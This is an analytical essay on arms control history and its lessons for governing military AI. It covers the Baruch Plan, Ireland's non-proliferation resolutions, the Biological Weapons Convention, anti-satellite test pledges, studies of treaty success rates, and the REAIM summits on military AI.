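The two governments also disagreed about who should act first. *The Manhattan Project* describes an American plan in which the United States would stop making bombs and destroy the ones it had only after the world had set up the authority. In the meantime, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories to inspectors and give up its own bomb project. The Soviet government wanted the United States to disarm before any authority existed.

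In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American atomic monopoly, according to Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He warned that the other side might find atomic bombs of its own, "and perhaps something else". This was propaganda, but his suspicion had a basis. Carnegie Endowment (2005) reports that prominent American officials increasingly thought their country could and should keep its monopoly, and that President Truman and Baruch would not compromise.

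Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. That seems right, but a fairer plan might have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, also blame the failure on early Cold War tensions, excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet side had put atomic energy last on a long agenda when the foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945. The Soviets may therefore have had little interest in any plan.

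A UN commission approved the American proposal at the end of 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it in the Security Council and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

The United States kept its monopoly for those three years, as it would have done without the plan. One small sign of influence is that American criticism apparently made the Soviet government rethink the wording of its disarmament proposals, though not its policy. In November 1946 Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the proposals for leaving out international control, and he suggested adding a point on it. There is no clear evidence that the United States gained anything on other subjects, and its relations with the Soviet Union got worse on most of them.

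### Ireland and the spread of nuclear weapons, 1958 to 1961

Ireland had no nuclear weapons. In *Address by Mr. Frank Aiken to the United Nations General Assembly* (Aiken, 1958), its minister for external affairs proposed that governments stop the spread of nuclear weapons as a first step out of the deadlock over disarmament. According to a United Nations document, he wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to supply the weapons to anyone else, and the Assembly to call on all other states not to make or acquire them. Those other states would later sign a convention and accept UN supervision of their peaceful nuclear work.

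The idea required much less of the nuclear powers than disarmament would have, since they would remain the only states with nuclear weapons. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war* show that American diplomats still opposed it at first. NATO had decided less than a year earlier to station American nuclear weapons with its European members, and a promise not to pass weapons on could have complicated that plan.

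In the first vote, a paragraph that only recognised the danger of the further spread of nuclear weapons passed by 37 votes to none, but 44 states abstained, and Aiken withdrew the rest of his proposal, as he told the Irish parliament the following May (Oireachtas, *Nuclear Disarmament*, 1959). He then got resolutions through the Assembly in 1959, 1960 and 1961. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* calls his tenacity exceptional.

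*Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (Ronan, 1961), a confidential report to Dublin, describes the delegation's important 1961 draft. The draft asked the nuclear powers to use their "best endeavours" to conclude an agreement that would bar them from giving the weapons away, bar other states from making or accepting them, and provide for inspections. The Assembly adopted the Irish resolution unanimously on 4 December 1961.

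One explanation for Ireland's success is that its identity and neutrality were diplomatic assets, as the historian O'Driscoll argues in *Ireland*. Ireland was outside NATO, and nobody could suspect it of protecting an arsenal. But it had mostly voted with the Western states since joining the UN in 1955. The Soviet Union evidently cared more about the text than about how Ireland usually voted.

The great powers then spent almost seven years turning the idea into a treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. If so, Ireland supplied a formula the superpowers could use once they wanted a treaty, but could not make them want one. Aiken seems to have understood this. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, he held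 throughout the 1960s that once the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the basics, everyone should sign without delaying over details.

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and nearly every state has joined. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and have built nuclear weapons, North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and Iraq ran a secret programme while it was a member. Even so, nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. American promises to protect allies may explain part of that difference.

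Ireland did receive recognition. Aiken was invited to sign the treaty first, which *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*, from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, says honoured the country's pioneering role. More than half a century later, Ireland's Permanent Mission to the United Nations still listed disarmament as one of five signature foreign policies in its own *Disarmament and Non-Proliferation*. With Ireland's part in the later weapons bans, disarmament became a lasting speciality.

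It is less clear whether Ireland gained anything outside disarmament. The Irish diplomat Frederick Boland became president of the General Assembly in 1960, and Ireland sat on the Security Council in 1962. The timing is consistent with Aiken's resolutions having helped, but Ireland had also sent troops to the UN force in the Congo in 1960, and Boland was an experienced ambassador with a good reputation of his own. There is no good evidence that the resolutions won either post. Historians have also become more doubtful that these years were a golden age of Irish diplomacy.

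### Biological weapons, 1968 to 1972

Governments had long discussed biological weapons, which spread disease, together with chemical weapons, and had made little progress on either. In 1968 Britain proposed a separate treaty for biological weapons, according to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018). CBW Events records that a British minister, Fred Mulley, introduced a full draft in Geneva on 10 July 1969. Britain had ended its own offensive programme in the 1950s, so it had no biological weapons to give up in the negotiations.

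Both superpowers had advanced biological weapons to give up by the late 1960s, according to Tucker and Mahan's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009). In November 1969 President Nixon renounced the American ones unconditionally and supported the principles of the British draft. His advisers had overwhelmingly agreed that the country did not need these weapons, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

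The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together. It changed its position in March 1971, and that August the United States and the Soviet Union put forward matching drafts. These became the basis of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972.

Britain lost parts of its text during the talks. Its draft had explicitly banned the use of biological weapons and provided for UN investigations, but the superpowers' version did neither. An article on helping the victims of an attack went through several versions, was dropped, and was restored just before the talks ended. Britain also changed its draft to follow the Americans. After Nixon renounced toxins (poisons that living things produce), the British government told parliament that its draft should cover them specifically, according to Hansard's *Biological Weapons (Toxins)*.

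The finished treaty had no inspections, and its members did not create even a small office to support it until 2006. The Soviet Union was one of the three countries, with Britain and the United States, that officially kept the treaty's records. In the years after signing, it secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

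Nixon's decision does not seem to have convinced the people whose trust mattered most. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding their work better. The United States had in fact stopped, but the Soviet Union could not inspect American laboratories and may also have had its own reasons for wanting to disbelieve it.

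The Nixon Foundation counts the convention as part of Nixon's legacy and describes it as the result of his 1969 decision. The decision probably did a lot to make the treaty possible, but Mulley had introduced the British draft four months earlier, so the foundation gives Nixon too much credit. The foundation also exists to promote his reputation, and its claim concerns only biological weapons. There is no clear evidence that Britain or the United States gained influence on other subjects, and Britain does not seem to have received much credit even for the treaty.

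### Anti-satellite missiles, 2022 to 2026

A missile launched from the ground can destroy a satellite by hitting it, but the pieces stay in orbit and can hit other satellites. The United States, Russia, China and India have all tested such missiles on their own satellites. In November 2021 a Russian test produced more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and seven people on the International Space Station sheltered in their capsules. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) counts 6,904 pieces from all four countries' weapons tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

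On 18 April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The State Department stressed that many others could verify this promise and encouraged them to make it too, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). That December, the UN General Assembly supported the idea by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained.

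Six countries had joined the United States' pledge not to carry out destructive anti-satellite missile tests by the end of October 2022: Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea. The members of the European Union followed in 2023. By about 2025, 37 countries had joined, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. None of the 37 had carried out such a test. Four countries have, and the United States is the only one of them that has promised to stop.

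Sooi (2023), in *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, interviewed representatives or experts from eight countries about their governments' positions, though none from a country that had abstained. Limiting debris was the main reason for support, especially among countries with only a few satellites to lose. South Africa's representative said that American briefings on debris were a key reason for the country's vote.

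But South Africa did not make the pledge itself. Its representative explained that developing countries often lack the technical and legal experts to work out what such a commitment would mean for them. The Philippine interviewee thought the countries with the missiles should be the ones to give up testing. These answers help explain why so many more states voted for the resolution than made the pledge.

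China and Russia gave several reasons for refusing. Both wanted a binding treaty against weapons in space and had drafted one. They complained that the American text still allowed countries to develop, deploy and use anti-satellite missiles. China's delegation called it a "cheat move". A Chinese expert told Sooi that the United States could still shoot down a satellite and say it wasn't a test, as it did in 2008, when it said it was protecting people on the ground. A Russian expert pointed to missile defence, which uses much the same technology, and admitted that the vote also reflected who was proposing the text.

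Some of this was rivalry, but the suspicion had some basis. An official from an American ally told Sooi that the United States wanted to keep some freedom to act in space and had chosen the narrow wording partly for that reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that a country with good missile defences does not need to destroy a satellite to know that it could, because satellites follow predictable paths. It also notes that the pledge mentioned Chinese and Russian tests but not American ones.

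By late 2026 the pledge was still in place but looked neglected. It has never become law, so any administration could drop it. In July the American delegation gave a UN working group seven proposals for responsible behaviour in space, and none of them mentioned the pledge, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*. The most recent destructive missile test on the Federation of American Scientists' list is Russia's in 2021. The norm may be part of the reason no later tests are listed, but such tests have little military value, so the countries might have avoided them anyway.

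Meanwhile the competition has moved to weapons already in orbit, which the pledge does not cover. The US military confirmed in autumn 2026 that it had deployed weapons there, according to ABC News' *Lack of transparency in what space weapons nations are pursuing* (2026). CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon* reports that in late October China tested an orbital weapon designed to physically hit its target, apparently without leaving a debris field. US Admiral Samuel Paparo said in December that China had tried to conceal the test, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026).

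The United States did gain a stronger position in UN votes on space for a time. According to the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*, it had often been on the defensive in those votes because it opposed the Russian and Chinese draft treaty without offering an alternative. In 2022 it had a popular proposal, and Russia and China voted against the majority.

This advantage did not last. According to Raju's *Space security governance* (2026), the United States and Israel were the only countries to vote against the UN's yearly resolution on preventing an arms race in space in 2025. By then the Trump administration was planning Golden Dome, a missile defence system with interceptors in orbit. Raju notes that this was awkward for the allies that had promoted responsible behaviour in space. There is no evidence that the pledge helped the United States on subjects other than space.

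### Giving something up or writing a text

A great power can offer to stop doing something that worries its rivals. Hughes offered to destroy American ships still under construction, and Nixon ended a working weapons programme. Ireland had no plans to build a bomb, so it could only promise not to start.

But the great powers mostly gave up things they did not value much. Hughes traded away bases he thought Congress would never pay for, Nixon's advisers considered biological weapons unnecessary, and the US armed forces had not destroyed a satellite with a missile since 2008. The atomic bomb was far more valuable, and the United States proposed to give it up only after the rest of the world had accepted controls. Rivals had good reason to ask what the leader would have left. Britain and Japan accepted the 1922 bargain because it also gave them something they wanted, but the Soviet Union saw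 little for itself in the 1946 plan.

A small state's text is easier to trust because the state has no arsenal to protect. But Ireland had nothing to offer the nuclear powers in return for accepting its proposal, and could not stop them from rewriting it. Britain's experience with biological weapons suggests that a middle power would do well to have a good draft ready in case a great power decides it no longer needs a weapon. Nixon's government could support Britain's existing text instead of starting from nothing. The drawback is that people will probably remember the great power's decision better than the draft.

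### What it costs to include the great powers

Bringing in the strongest states usually takes longer. Aiken's idea took almost ten years to become a treaty, and the British proposal on biological weapons took nearly four, whereas the landmine treaty was signed fourteen months after Canada's invitation. The Washington conference was much faster than any of these, but only a few governments had large fleets, and all of them wanted to avoid the cost of more ships. The delay seems to depend mostly on how long the great powers take to decide that an agreement suits them.

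Getting the great powers to agree also means weakening the rules. The naval treaty left smaller warships out of its ratios, the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention included no inspections. Narrowing a proposal does not always secure agreement. The United States limited its anti-satellite pledge to a single kind of test, but Russia, China and India still did not join.

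A great power that joins a treaty may still break it. The Soviet Union violated the biological weapons treaty for about two decades, a much worse record than that of the members of the cluster munitions ban. The Soviet signature made other countries less safe in one respect, because the United States had already destroyed its stocks and had no right to inspect Soviet sites.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty would have done far less to limit the spread of nuclear weapons without the superpowers, which controlled much of the technology and could put pressure on their allies. A leader therefore has to judge whether the great powers are needed to make a rule work or only to make it look universal. In November 2026, the states that kept the autonomous weapons talks in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) accepted further delay to keep the great powers involved.

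## How often do arms control initiatives succeed, and what decides it?

Waiting for the great powers makes sense only if the delay improves the chance that an agreement will work. Researchers have some evidence on how often past initiatives succeeded and why, but they do not all define success the same way.

### What counts as success

An arms control initiative can be judged by whether it produces an agreed text, attracts many members, wins the compliance of the states that matter, or reduces harm. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 looks more successful by some of these measures than by others.

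If success means that governments agree on a text, the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty succeeded before it had changed anything. It has also done well on membership. More than 190 states belong and only North Korea has withdrawn, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is harder to judge. CSIS notes that no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. But the three nuclear-armed states that never joined were not bound by it, and the five recognised nuclear powers' promise to negotiate disarmament looks weak. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, has expired, and President Trump did not accept President Putin's proposal to keep to its main limits for another year, according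 to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. China is building up its arsenal. Governments that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can reasonably be pleased with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but those that joined in the hope of disarmament have good reason to feel cheated.

As for harm, far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people feared in the 1960s. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, a 2026 paper, observes that researchers have mostly judged the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by the absence of new nuclear states. But the forecasts of the 1960s may have been wrong.

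Governments also want different things from arms control. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued several of these at once in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A government that wanted to hold back a rival may be satisfied with an agreement that leaves the world no safer.

### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

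In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to work out how much of the nuclear restraint since 1968 the NPT had caused. Of thirteen earlier statistical studies, six found that the treaty was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

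The main difficulty in judging whether a nonproliferation treaty works is that states choose whether to join. A country that never wanted the bomb will join gladly, receive help with civilian nuclear technology, and look like a success for the treaty. Another country may want the bomb but join under pressure from its allies, and later find that inspectors and the threat of sanctions make it harder to build one. The treaty restrains only the second country. Researchers cannot easily tell the two apart, because a government with nuclear ambitions has strong reason to hide them.

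Fuhrmann and Lupu therefore estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year. They then matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. The estimated chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it.

This is the best statistical evidence that an arms control treaty changed what states did, but it isn't conclusive. Fuhrmann and Lupu could match countries only on what they could measure, which excludes a secret desire for nuclear weapons. They calculated that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result. CSIS still suggests that the question may be unanswerable, because states choose whether to join, and even plentiful, accurate data would not remove that problem. Even half the estimated effect would matter a great deal. However,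 inspections and pressure from powerful states backed the NPT, so the result is weak evidence of what a political declaration on AI could do without either.

### A list of 44 attempts

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) offers the broadest comparison, covering attempts to limit weapons from ancient Hindu laws against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Scharre and Lamberth count an attempt as successful only if it restrained what states developed, produced, deployed or used. They relied on historical judgement and built on earlier work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof.

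Scharre and Lamberth give a verdict on each of 44 entries but no overall success rate. Grouping their verdicts gives these totals.

| Verdict | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful, at least in general | 25 | Blinding lasers, weapons in Antarctica, the NPT |
| Partly successful | 4 | Incendiary weapons, exports of missile technology |
| Short-lived, or later collapsed | 6 | Interwar navies, intermediate-range missiles |
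| Failed | 6 | The medieval crossbow, bombing of undefended cities |
| Unknown | 3 | Poisoned arrows in ancient India |

Leaving out the three unknowns, 25 of 41 attempts succeeded, or 61 percent. Adding the partial successes raises the figure to 71 percent.

Scharre and Lamberth are generous in some of their verdicts. They list the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful "with some exceptions", although one of those exceptions was the Soviet Union's enormous secret programme. They list the bans on landmines and cluster munitions the same way, but elsewhere call the resulting restraint "mixed". Their counting is also somewhat arbitrary. One entry covers six treaties on nuclear testing, four of which appear again under nuclear-free zones.

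### The proposals that left no record

A bigger problem is that only one of the list's 44 entries, on early attempts to ban submarines, concerns a proposal that never led to a ratified agreement, a decree or an unspoken understanding. The list omits others, such as the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy.

Scharre and Lamberth name 17 years between 1874 and 1938 in which the leading military powers met to discuss arms control, but ten of those years don't appear in their table. This gives an idea of how much diplomacy produces nothing that such a table could include, though the ten years don't represent ten separate failures, because some of the meetings were part of the same long negotiation. Other proposals never reached a conference. A foreign ministry may have sounded out two or three governments, received discouraging replies and dropped the idea.

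Nobody knows how many failed initiatives have been forgotten. Adding 20 to the count would lower the success rate from 61 to 41 percent, and adding 60 would lower it to 25 percent.

States also tend to propose what they expect to pass, so the proposals on record probably address easier security problems than average. But governments sometimes propose what they know a rival will reject, in order to embarrass it. The success rate therefore partly reflects how governments choose their proposals.

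The 61 percent therefore measures, at most, how often agreements that governments had already reached, and that historians remembered, restrained anyone. It does not measure the chances of a new proposal on AI. If one proposal in three became an agreement, and 61 percent of those agreements worked, about one proposal in five would succeed. Some of those successes would owe little to the agreement, because the states would have held back anyway.

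Comparisons within the list are more reliable, because one can ask why some agreements lasted longer than others without knowing how many proposals are missing, but they can still mislead. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that legal status has little or no bearing on whether an agreement succeeds. That would be welcome to states leading on AI, which have spent years arguing over whether a text should be binding. All six entries without legal force had at least some success. But three of the six were unspoken understandings, such as the superpowers' restraint on neutron bombs, and people notice such understandings only when they work.

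### Why most arms races produce no agreement

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, avoid part of this problem by looking at failed negotiations as well as successful ones. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Two rivals would both save money if they could agree to arm less and settle their disputes on the terms they would have reached anyway, so Coe and Vaynman ask why such agreements are rare.

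Fear that the other side will cheat is the usual explanation for why rival states don't agree to limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can prove it is not cheating by letting inspectors in. But inspectors who see enough to confirm that a military base contains no banned weapons may also see how to attack it.

Their model has one state that could arm in secret and another that watches it. In a deal, the watching state rewards the other for staying unarmed. Leaving out a discount for future gains, cheating does not pay if

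(p + d(1 − p)) × R ≥ p × G − k

where p is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, d is the chance that the watching state detects the attempt, R is the reward the cheat would lose, G is what it would gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of arming. The left side is the expected loss, because the cheat forfeits its reward if it gets caught or if its new weapons become visible. Suppose p is 10 percent, R is 10, G is 65 and k is 1. The right side is then 5.5, and the chance of detection has to be at least 50 percent.

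The inspected state can accept only so much inspection before the other side would learn enough that it would do better to attack, or to build weapons that exploit what it had learned, than to keep the deal. If that limit is a detection rate of 30 percent, no deal is possible, because the other side needs at least 50 percent, but if the limit is 70 percent, any detection rate between 50 and 70 percent will do. If spies and satellites can reach 50 percent alone, the two states need no inspectors.

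The interwar naval treaties fit this pattern well. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so governments could count each other's ships without inspections. They could not count aircraft this way, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks had run, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

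After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But Saddam also lived in them, and he had reason to fear inspections because the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. When Iraq obstructed the inspectors, senior American officials took this as a sign that it had something to hide. But Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, seven years before the United States invaded.

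Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that verify compliance without revealing military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed giving inspectors access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing how the permitted ones worked. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987.

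Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries. That shows the cases are important, but it doesn't mean that inspections were the obstacle in 40 percent of failures. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic hawks object mainly because the proposed inspections are too weak, so their opposition reflects the same trade-off. This is persuasive for the Cold War, though some politicians would surely oppose any limit.

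Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability and its rivals want to upset it. But in the model, the two sides already want opposite things, and they can still gain by saving money. The 1987 missile treaty was such a deal. It eventually collapsed, so Trachtenberg may be closer to the truth about how long these agreements last.

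### How AI compares

Of the five conditions that recur in this research, the most important is military value, since states rarely give up a weapon that wins battles. They weigh that value against how horrible the weapon seems. Chemical weapons are useful, if only because they force the enemy to fight in gas masks, but most states have decided that the suffering and the risk of retaliation outweigh this. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, but the states that have them keep them because they are so effective.

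Agreements also need a clear rule, which is why "no gas" held up better in war than complicated rules on when a submarine could sink a merchant ship. States must be able to tell whether others are complying. It also helps if few states hold the weapon, because fewer have to agree.

The table applies these conditions to three kinds of AI. The entries are rough judgements.

| | Autonomous weapons | AI in nuclear command | Frontier AI |
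|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | High, and already visible in Ukraine | Doubtful for the launch decision, higher for early warning | Potentially very high, with huge civilian value as well |
| Horror or stigma | Strong among campaigners, weaker among governments | Strong | Disputed, because experts disagree about the risks |
| Clear line | Difficult, because autonomy comes in degrees | Fairly clear for launch, unclear for advice to commanders | None agreed |
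| Ability to verify | Poor | Very poor | Partial, through chips and data centres |
| Number of holders | Many, and growing | Nine at most | A few companies in a few countries |

Verification is the hardest condition to meet for all three. A missile that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that does not. Inspectors could examine its software, but Scharre and Lamberth point out that an army could update it as soon as the inspectors left. They suggest limiting features that outsiders can see. For instance, states worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads.

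Recent events show that hardware is much easier to monitor than software. The United States detected China's orbital weapon test in October 2026 despite China's alleged attempt to conceal it, but satellites cannot detect a change to a drone's targeting software. Even physical tests can be disputed, as US officials now accuse China of a secret nuclear explosion in 2020.

Detection is also of little use if nobody objects. Chesterman (2026) writes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its cause. Their silence makes a stigma against these weapons less likely to form.

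A limit on AI in nuclear command would be the most clearly defined and would apply to the fewest states. Chesterman, reviewing a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, reports that such a limit seems to be gaining traction, though four nuclear powers voted against the General Assembly's version in December 2025. It would also be the hardest to inspect, because a country that opened its nuclear command systems to a rival would be showing it how to disable them. Some bans have worked without inspections, such as the one on expanding bullets, but soldiers and doctors can see what a bullet does. Other states might discover what a nuclear command system does only in a crisis. An agreement would therefore depend mostly on each nuclear power's own fear of an accident.

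The best hope for controlling frontier AI is the hardware, because developers need large numbers of specialised chips and few factories can make them. Hatz found several proposals to control chips much as governments control the materials for nuclear bombs. Jeffrey Ding, in a work included in that review, studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals. He concluded that the more complex technologies required a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Data centres are likely to raise the same difficulty. As Chesterman stresses, private companies also largely decide what to build in them, so a government would have to control its own industry before it could promise anything to other states.

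A rule limiting computing power could also go out of date if developers learned to train dangerous systems with fewer chips. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but the wording did not cover the canisters from which Germany released gas in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth advise writing rules for new technology around what a weapon is meant to do, as the ban on blinding lasers does.

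### Leadership and circumstances

None of these studies estimates how much the leading state contributed to an agreement's success. The conditions Scharre and Lamberth identify mostly concern the weapon and the states that hold it. The condition closest to leadership is public campaigning, which Crootof considers "far from decisive". Fuhrmann and Lupu compared members of the NPT with non-members, so their figures don't measure the effect of Ireland's early resolutions. Coe and Vaynman's model does not include a sponsoring state.

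Historians give circumstances a large role too. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used Cold War arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because they feared these could lead to war. Chesterman thinks that major changes in international institutions need a crisis, such as the two world wars, though he acknowledges that governments acted quickly to protect the ozone layer. If he is right, a state that leads on AI may have to wait for a crisis before it can bring about major institutional change.

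Nobody has measured the effect of leadership, so it would be a mistake to conclude that it doesn't matter. Almost every agreement on the list of 44 had some kind of sponsor, so having one cannot explain why some agreements lasted and others did not. A fair test would compare similar proposals with energetic and half-hearted sponsors, but proposals with half-hearted sponsors are the most likely to have left no record.

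A leading state can do little about a weapon's military value or the number of states that hold it, but it has more control over how an agreement is drafted. The sponsors of the cluster munitions ban wrote a flat prohibition and put the exceptions in the definition, which let Australia keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank charges. A leader can also make a later agreement easier, as the landmine ban probably did for cluster munitions. So circumstances seem to decide whether an agreement is possible, while leadership affects whether governments reach it, how soon, and how well they write it. No one can measure how much each contributes. For frontier AI, a leading state's most valuable contribution may be an equivalent of the 1987 missile sensor, which would let inspectors check a data centre without learning its owner's secrets.

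## What have the states that led on military AI achieved and gained?

Military AI meets few of the conditions that have helped past agreements, and none of the states discussed here is a great power. The Netherlands, South Korea and Spain have led on military AI in general, Austria on autonomous weapons, and Mexico on AI in nuclear command. Austria, Mexico, the Netherlands and South Korea have won large majorities at the United Nations for non-binding texts. It is harder to find out what they gained, partly because governments announce what they did but seldom say what others gave them in return.

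### Three summits and three texts

The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. South Korea held the second in Seoul with the Netherlands, Britain, Kenya and Singapore. Spain held the third in A Coruña. Each summit ended with a text for governments to endorse.

| Summit | Text | Endorsements | What it asks of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | To use military AI responsibly and lawfully, and to keep discussing how |
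| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | To follow international law and ethical principles, with safeguards against malfunctions and unintended consequences |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 later | To accept 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training |

The texts have become more specific, but they still leave governments a lot of discretion. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* reports that the 2026 text encourages states to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security". The text also lists benefits, such as better protection of civilians, less danger to soldiers and better-informed decisions, before it turns to the risks (REAIM, 2026). An army that is buying AI could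 endorse most of this without changing its plans.

The first summit put military AI high on the agenda of many states, according to Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute. The organisers then held five regional consultations in 2024 and five more in 2025. By the second round, states in every region reported progress on national AI strategies, defence policies or practical matters such as procurement and legal review. Afina attributes this partly to the regional meetings. This is plausible, but South Korea and Spain paid for the study, and armies that were adopting AI would have needed such policies anyway.

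The 2023 summit also set up an independent commission on military AI. The commission's report came out in September 2025, when South Korea presented it at the UN Security Council. The third summit had been postponed from that month to February 2026, so the report gave the organisers a result to present in the meantime.

### Why endorsements fell

Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the text there. The United States, which had endorsed the first two summits' texts, did not, and neither did China, which had already stayed out in Seoul. The total has since risen to 45 governments, including the nuclear-armed states of Britain, France and Pakistan, according to the Spanish foreign ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The fall from Seoul is therefore about a quarter, compared with 43 percent on the day of the summit.

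One explanation is that the great powers withdrew and others followed. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, note that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than in Seoul. They argue that governments unsure of their future relations with Washington find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. Several people at the summit told Reuters much the same. The American withdrawal also went beyond REAIM. The same month, the United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on civilian AI, and its delegate said that the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies", AP reports.

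In the other explanation, the organisers bear more of the responsibility. Afina, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. If so, the organisers asked for more than their supporters would accept. They may also have weakened their own summit. The Netherlands and South Korea had opened a UN discussion of military AI with a resolution in 2024, and many states in the regional consultations preferred to discuss the subject there. A government that had voted for the resolution could reasonably think it had already shown its support.

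The UN votes count against a simple version of the first explanation. In December 2025, 167 states voted for the Dutch and South Korean resolution even though the United States opposed it. In February, America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the scientific panel despite strong US objections. Governments were evidently willing to disagree with Washington in public when they had little to lose, but signing 20 principles for their own armed forces was a bigger commitment.

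Bruun and colleagues list 50 main sponsors of the December resolution, and 12 of them are missing from Spain's list of endorsers. The 12 include Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had just left the landmine treaty along with Finland. These four depend heavily on American protection, which fits the first explanation, but they also fear Russia and may not want to limit a technology they could need in a war. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described this as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible restrictions but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. However, Finland did endorse the text, and some of the missing states may have had more ordinary reasons, such as not attending.

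Singapore, Turkey, Kenya and Chile hosted regional consultations in 2024, and Pakistan hosted one in 2025. All five endorsed the 2026 text. Giving countries a role may make them more likely to stay involved, although those that offer to host are probably keener to begin with.

Both explanations seem partly right, but the evidence does not show how much each contributed. Even if the United States was mostly responsible for the fall, the organisers could not persuade hesitant governments to sign without it, which is a sign that their influence was limited.

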